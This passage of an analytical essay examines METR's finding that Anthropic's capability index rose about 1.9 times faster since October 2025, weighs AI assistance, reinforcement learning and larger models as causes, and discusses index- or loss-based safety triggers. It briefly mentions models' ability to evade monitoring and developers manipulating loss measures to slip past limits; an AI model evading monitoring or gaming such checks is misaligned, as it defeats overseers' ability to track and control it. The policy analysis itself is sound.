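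Opus 4.7 didn't affect Anthropic's slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so didn't advance the frontier. The calculation therefore excluded the most informative model for distinguishing a level shift from a slope change.

### What METR found in November

Anthropic then invited METR to examine its internal data. METR worked from mid-August to late October and published its assessment on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR's researchers studied the scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

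METR estimated that the AECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's new trend line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15. Both slopes are close to those in the April card with the break at Opus 4.5. The pace of 67.4 points a year from the later break did not last. It would have taken Anthropic from about 153 points in February to about 205 by mid-November, but its best internal model scored 186.3.

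METR's overall estimate, based partly on evidence it could not publish, is that the pace doubled on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The finding is therefore much stronger for Anthropic than for the industry.

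The unreleased models are the main reason to reject a one-time jump. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped at Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models that followed improved too quickly to fit that view. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in a system card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models, to about 1.9 times.

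Later scores support METR's conclusion. Mythos Preview is at about 161 points on the April card's chart. From there, Anthropic would have reached about 170 by mid-November at the old pace of 15 points a year, or about 179 at METR's 29 points a year. The unreleased model's actual score of 186.3 is above both, perhaps because Anthropic changed its benchmarks or refitted the index in between.

Recent AECI figures differ slightly between publications. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives that model 177.12 points, while Kaplan's article gives Claude Fable 5.2 179.4, and suggests that the two may weight benchmarks differently. The 2.3-point difference equals about four weeks of progress at the new pace. Comparing scores within Kaplan's article avoids this problem. There, the score of Anthropic's best internal model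 rose 4.5 points between September and November, or roughly 27 points a year, which is close to METR's trend.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance would have added 80% of the earlier pace and everything else 20%. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

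Readers can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR writes that the company wanted to withhold information that might speed up its competitors. Even the full evidence was inconclusive. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might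 already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Other lines through the same points

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a smaller change in slope also fit the data well.

| Fit | Result |
|---|---|
| METR, two lines | Slope 1.9 times the old one |
| Jump at Mythos Preview, then a new slope | Slope 1.63 times the old one |
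| The same, with the new slope starting 10 weeks later | Slope 1.69 times the old one |
| Opus models only | 34.8 points a year |

A jump would explain about 30% of the acceleration that METR's two lines show, because the pace would have increased by 63% instead of 90%. The ten-week delay allows for the time researchers need to use a better model and train its successor. dprkay compared the lines by eye and didn't test whether the jump improves the fit enough to justify an extra parameter.

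The Opus models are the best evidence that model size alone doesn't explain the faster gains. If it did, the Opus line would have continued at about 14 points a year, but it rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line's 27 to 29. However, the smaller models may partly have been catching up through distillation, in which case this pace can't last. In April, Opus 4.7 was 4.8 points behind Mythos Preview relative to the old trend, a gap that would close in 7 to 10 months at those rates. Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos line.

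dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. Two straight lines could not show such a gradual speed-up. The error bars are also wide enough that noise may explain part of the pattern. Two of the unreleased models share release dates with public ones and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same pretrained model.

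### AI assistance as the cause

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The amount of code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times its 2021–2024 level.

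METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this increase implies researchers' total output more than doubled under every economic model considered. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

But doubling researchers' output doesn't double the pace of AI progress. Cotra gives a simple model of the difference. Capabilities grow partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because they find better algorithms. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Suppose that half of past progress came from algorithms. If AI multiplies the work researchers get done by U, and computing power grows as before, progress speeds up by a factor of

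0.5 + 0.5 × U^β

where β measures how much extra labor helps when experiments don't become more plentiful. Cotra treats labor and experiments as equally important, which means a β of 0.5. For progress to double, algorithms must then improve three times as fast, and researchers must get nine times as much done.

Anthropic was much more pessimistic about the effect of labor. In April, it estimated that productivity would have to increase 40-fold to double the pace, which corresponds to a β of about 0.3 in this formula. The table shows how much the results depend on β.

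| Increase in researchers' productivity | Speed-up of progress, β = 0.5 | Speed-up of progress, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 12 times | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 40 times | 3.7 | 2.0 |

In an informal poll about Mythos Preview with 130 responses, Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain at about 4x, and Cotra cites later self-reports of about 12x. The later figure could explain all of METR's doubling if β is 0.5, but only about 60% of it if β is 0.3. Both figures come from self-reports, which METR had already criticized. Cotra adds that new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, so the productivity gain must keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

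Data from OpenAI is some evidence against AI assistance being the main cause. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI researchers' use of AI rose about tenfold from July to November 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher hardly increased. Grendel1209 argues that if AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have sped up a lot too. But AI may help researchers choose better experiments without running more of them, and OpenAI's pretraining loss did start falling faster in 2026.

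Anthropic's own researchers also disagree about the cause. METR's report quotes 11 of them, by dprkay's count. One ranked hiring as the top cause, and another placed it in the top two. A third favored an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Larger models can explain the jump at Mythos Preview better than they can explain the year of faster progress. Some observers guessed that Anthropic had used an unusual amount of computing power to train Mythos Preview. But 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, later wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train. His statement covers only most models, so Mythos Preview could still be an exception. METR's finding on compute doesn't rule this out either, because it concerns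 how fast training compute was growing, and a single large model could still raise the scores once.

More reinforcement learning is a stronger rival to AI assistance as an explanation for the speed-up. It can raise AECI scores without any improvement in pretraining, and nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic simply got the gains from it that OpenAI had got in 2024. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

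But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't explain why Anthropic's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. The acceleration may therefore have had more than one cause. Reinforcement learning could have started it in late 2025, and better pretraining, perhaps with AI's help, could have sustained it. This order fits METR's view that AI's contribution grew over the year, and it would explain why a single break date fits the data poorly.

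### Data that would separate the causes

The most useful public evidence would be the AECI score of every Anthropic model since 2024, along with its size, its training compute and the date it was ready. Outsiders could then compare models trained with the same amount of compute. The acceleration would disappear in that comparison if larger models had caused it. If it remained, better methods must have caused it, though the comparison couldn't show whether people or AI had found them.

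Anthropic could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by publishing results for several versions of one pretrained model. A commenter on Lifland's post infers from Kaplan's loss chart that Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 share their pretraining. If so, the gap between their AECI scores measures what later training added. Similar pairs from 2024 and 2025 would show whether later training had begun to add more per month. The loss figures would have to come from a fixed procedure, because *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) notes that a developer can change them by organizing training or formatting the test differently.

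AI assistance is the hardest cause to isolate, because Anthropic's researchers all got better models at about the same time as they got more colleagues and new training methods. Anthropic could separate these causes by giving its newest internal model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others, then comparing how much each team's methods improve a standard model for the same computing power. This experiment would also measure the effect of labor, which Cotra and Anthropic have so far had to assume.

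## How should indices be used to forecast progress and trigger safety measures?

A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing what caused it, but has to choose which slope to extend. A company or regulator that ties safety measures to an index must also decide how much evidence of faster progress is enough to act on.

### How much a forecast depends on the slope

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. Over three years, these slopes lead to capabilities 1.0 unit apart. To convert a capability C into a time horizon in minutes, the researchers use

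time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

so each extra unit makes the time horizon about 40 times as long. The two slopes give forecasts that differ by a factor of 3.5 after one year, 12 after two and about 40 after three.

Ho and colleagues used a single slope of 0.55 units a year to forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom, which is the spread that uncertainty in the single slope (0.45 to 0.67) produces over three years. The interval therefore makes no allowance for a trend break. Both slopes from the researchers' two-line fit lie outside 0.45 to 0.67.

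We can already check the first year or so. The table starts from GPT-5's capability of 2.65 in August 2025 and extends each slope to 20 November 2026, when METR published new measurements.

| Slope (units a year) | Capability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.352 | 3.10 | 16 hours |
| 0.55 | 3.36 | 41 hours |
| 0.689 | 3.54 | 80 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which falls between the first two rows of the table. On the ECI, however, progress was faster than expected, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above the line for reasoning models. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-5, which would imply a time horizon of about 100 hours if each 5-point gain still corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. METR used new, harder tasks, which may explain much of the gap, but the relationship between the index and task length may also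 have changed.

A forecast that goes through an index has two steps, and an error in either affects the result. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used models' release dates to predict their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers. It then used those ratings to predict scores on three benchmarks of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. It made separate forecasts for models with basic tools and prompts and for models with carefully optimized ones, because the same model can score very differently with each.

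In Ho and colleagues' back-test, a line fitted to data from before September 2024 fell slightly short of the following year's progress. They meant this to be a hard case and chose the date because reasoning models were about to appear. Every later record-setter in their data was a reasoning model. Even a slight error on the capability scale can mean a large error in task length, since 0.2 units correspond to a doubling. A forecaster who had extended the slope from before the April break would have done much worse. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.81 in June 2024, that slope leads to 2.21 in August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. The forecast time horizon would have been too short by a factor of five.

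### Allowing for further breaks

One remedy is to fit the line only to recent models, so that an earlier, slower pace doesn't lower the forecast. But this makes the slope less precise, because there are fewer models and they cover less time. If models arrive at a steady rate, halving the period makes the slope's standard error 2.8 times as large. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI's slope after April 2024 was 13 to 18 points a year. Over three years, that difference grows to 15 points, which is a factor of eight in task length if task length doubles every 5 points. The method also assumes that the recent pace will last.

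A forecaster can instead assign probabilities to several slopes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 0.352 units a year, a 60% chance of 0.689 and a 20% chance of twice that. After a year, the time horizon would be about 4, 13 or 160 times as long. The median is 13 times, but the average is 41 times, and four-fifths of that average comes from the fastest case, which has only a 20% chance. The forecast should therefore give the whole range of outcomes, since the average alone would mislead.

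The pace of AI progress seems to have changed twice in about four years, in 2024 and, at least at Anthropic, in late 2025. If such changes keep occurring at random about once every two years, the chance of at least one more in the next three years is 78%. Two events are far too few to estimate the rate well, but a forecaster who extends a single trend line assumes that the chance is zero.

The remaining option is to fit a separate curve for each technique, as Epoch AI did for ordinary and reasoning models. Such curves can help forecast how far a known technique will go, but they can't predict when the next one will arrive.

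### A forecast of a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* took this approach in February 2026 and predicted that progress would soon level off. Its formula is

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. For models without reasoning, the second term is zero. Because the two parts multiply, rapid gains in one can keep the total growing quickly while the other flattens. The researchers prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one passes its midpoint, and then levels off. In their view, anyone who extends METR's exponential trend is betting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time.

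The formula, fitted to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025, had inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base capabilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. A single S-curve fitted to the same time horizons had its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

The single S-curve typically missed the measured horizons by 5 minutes, the two-part formula by 14 and METR's exponential curve by 18. The researchers caution that this comparison isn't rigorous, because the curves have different numbers of parameters and were fitted in different ways. Measuring errors in minutes also makes the comparison depend almost entirely on the newest models. For example, a 10% error on GPT-5's 138 minutes counts 30 times as much as a 50% error on GPT-4's 5 minutes.

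The single S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a time horizon of 138 minutes, so the ceiling could not be much more than 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the data, reached 4.8 hours on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on METR's revised tasks in the month the paper appeared.

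The two-part formula allowed more growth, but not much after June 2026. Reasoning was already halfway to its ceiling, so further gains from it could at most double the time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, a rate that would nearly triple them between 6 June and 20 November. Their average includes earlier months, so it doesn't directly measure growth since June, but they found rapid improvement rather than a plateau.

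The assumption that base capabilities had flattened also held up poorly. Cotra and Denain date the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to February 2026. The forecasters could add a third S-curve for these gains, but only after seeing them. They had presented their forecast as a competing hypothesis to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they also considered continued exponential growth plausible.

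### Tying safety measures to a change of pace

Unlike a forecast, which can be revised when it turns out wrong, a safety rule has to specify in advance what will happen when progress speeds up. AI companies' current rules differ, and outsiders often can't check them because the rules rely on private tests. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common minimum thresholds with a shared method of measurement. They argue that without these, a company with weak rules pressures its competitors to weaken theirs.

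For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they base thresholds on expected harm. For automated AI research, they use the pace of progress, because such research could worsen many kinds of harm, including loss of control over AI. Their procedure is to choose a measure of AI progress, estimate its baseline trend and determine whether a new model breaks that trend. They think such a threshold would cover what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already say in their rules.

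The ECI is a natural choice of measure, since it outlasts single benchmarks and a group outside the AI companies maintains it. But the baseline must stay fixed. Suppose the pace of progress grows by 30% every year. If each year is compared with the one before, the ratio will always be 1.3 and never reach a threshold of 2. With a fixed baseline, it will reach 2 after about two years and eight months.

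Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether the cause of faster progress matters. It does under Anthropic's rule, and the company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that the company has already crossed it. Such disagreements are likely when most of the evidence about causes is private, so a rule should name who settles them. A rule that ignored causes would be simpler, and faster progress leaves less time for safety work whatever its cause. However, a company that was only catching up after a stall could also trigger such a rule.

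Any rule based on public scores will react late. Suppose the ECI's pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, a new model sets a record every three months, and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. After three months, the standard error of the new slope is 8.5 points a year, too large to confirm a change of 14. After six months and a third record, it is 4.2, and the doubling is fairly clear. By then the index is 7 points above the old trend, equal to half a year of progress at the old pace. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, which adds to the delay. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covers the period since October 2025, but the public learned of it only in November 2026.

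### The cost of false and missed alarms

Ho and colleagues' detector raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated series without an acceleration. If a regulator applied it every three months and paused the training of new models for three months after each alarm, training would be paused more than a third of the time even if progress were steady. If the four tests in a year were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 85%. The actual chance would be lower because the tests share most of their data.

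A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more real accelerations. The table compares three rules over 1,000 reviews, assuming the pace has really doubled in 100 of them. The first uses the 38% detector, which is assumed to catch every doubling. The second uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate that catches 80% of doublings. The third follows the 38% detector with a separate check that confirms 90% of real doublings and 20% of false alarms.

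| Rule | Doublings caught | Doublings missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive detector | 100 | 0 | 342 | 23% |
| Strict test | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
| Sensitive detector, then a separate check | 90 | 10 | 68 | 57% |

The sensitive detector produces 20 fewer misses than the strict test but 297 more false alarms. It is the better rule only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

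If a rule failed for a year to detect that the pace of progress had doubled, models would improve as much in that year as planners had expected in two, and safety work scheduled for two years would have only one. Cotra argues that acceleration may compound. If it does, a year's delay in detecting it could do more than twice as much harm as a six-month delay.

These considerations favor a two-stage response. An alarm from the index should start an investigation, which takes little effort, and only a confirmed acceleration should trigger a pause or another disruptive measure. The confirmation has to use separate evidence, because recalculating the index from mostly the same benchmarks would repeat many of the first test's errors.

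### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a safety trigger that doesn't depend on detecting a trend break (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He argues that AI developers should use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards, because new capabilities come mainly from models' getting better at predicting text. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

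Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss falls to about 0.68–0.70 but does not predict which ones. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a model at that level typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%.

A limit on a model's performance level is statistically simpler than a limit on the pace of improvement, because testers need to measure only one model once, while estimating a new slope requires several models. But the slope still determines how soon models reach the limit. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the pace since February, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, compared with 17 and 28 months at the earlier pace.

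A common limit also requires comparable measurements. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. An Anthropic model would therefore look closer to the limit than an OpenAI model that predicts the same text equally well. Testers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and using the same text for every company. Mowshowitz suggests publishing each company's own trend first, because the change from one model to the next is informative even without a common scale.

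Kaplan, who replied for Anthropic on 4 December, considers loss an excellent research tool that helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, summarized in the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

The main drawback is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds, from Anthropic's response, that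 companies could use the time gained by a limit to find better training methods.

Kaplan would therefore track three things besides loss: models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An index such as the AECI could measure the first. The third is the hardest to measure, as METR's work at Anthropic showed.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, examines a simple version of Pachocki's proposal in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least a few months. It concludes that this would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development. It also gives an extreme example of how easy loss is to manipulate. A model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still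 be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. To look for those, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

Larsen and colleagues worry more that, while a limit is in force, companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in large training runs. If a company then broke the limit, or the limit was lifted, capabilities could quickly return to almost the old trend. Others could also steal the unused discoveries. The group would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too. They also think it's plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which a limit on loss wouldn't prevent.

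They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it. They think a delay is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good, and that companies can improve an incomplete standard later.

Kaplan's objections are stronger against using loss alone than against using it alongside an index. Suppose developers in early 2025 had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.88 or an AECI score of 145, whichever came first. GPT-4.5 (loss 0.876, score 137) would have reached only the loss limit, and o3 (loss 0.902, score 149) only the score limit. A company would have to manipulate both measures to evade such a rule. Developers can also measure loss earlier, before they begin reinforcement learning, whereas an index requires a finished model.

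### Publishing an index that others can check

Index publishers should also publish the underlying scores, with separate trends for each developer and subject. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether opposite changes in two skills have canceled out, or whether a break in the frontier trend only reflects a different developer taking the lead. Epoch AI already publishes each model's score with its interval, release date and developer. In its data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2 points, but their 90% intervals were 7 to 8 points wide and largely overlapped. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI's new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Separate trends for more subjects would require new data. Epoch AI says it would like to add benchmarks outside programming and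 mathematics, but few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models.

The publisher should choose the break test before seeing the results. Anthropic's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview showed that a company free to choose the break date afterwards could report almost any conclusion. A fixed plan would specify the baseline period, the dates to search, the smallest change that counts, the number of models required after a break and the acceptable rate of false alarms. If the benchmarks change, the publisher should run the test on both the old and new versions.

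Other signs of acceleration can provide the separate check. In spring 2026, soon after the jump at Mythos Preview, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared that jump with evidence from outside the benchmarks.

| Sign | Change | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AECI | About six months of progress in two | A single unusual or unusually large model |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini | Grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026 | Anthropic's growing share of the total |
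| Researchers' productivity | Fourfold gain, by Anthropic staff's own estimate | People overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Price of renting AI chips | Up 30% in four months, after falling about 30% a year | A temporary surge in demand for coding tools |

Revenue is hard to manipulate because customers have to pay, but total revenue across companies can mislead in the same way as a frontier with changing leaders. Suppose one company's revenue starts at 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another's starts at 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Todd saw this pattern in real figures, where OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

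The price of computing power is a less direct sign. If AI can do more valuable work on the same chips, companies should be willing to pay more to rent them. Todd estimated that a chip costing about $2 an hour could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, which leaves a lot of room for the price to rise. But a chip shortage would also raise the price, even if AI weren't improving faster.

Some checks that look independent rely on the same data. Todd noted that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the ECI's existing trend, although it was well above Anthropic's trend. A commenter replied that those estimates were only Anthropic's own scores converted to the ECI's scale, so the apparent disagreement between the two indices came from one set of data.

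Todd concluded that it was too early to tell, and thought the most likely explanation was a fluke or an unusually large training run. That was reasonable after one model, but later models kept up the faster pace. Todd had also listed what to watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two major releases would be above the ECI's trend and whether chip prices would keep rising. Readers could therefore update the conclusion without inventing a new test.

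More direct evidence has to come from the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let several outside organizations verify such figures. When companies keep evidence secret, evaluators can at least disclose how much their conclusions depend on it. METR secured that right before assessing Anthropic and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.
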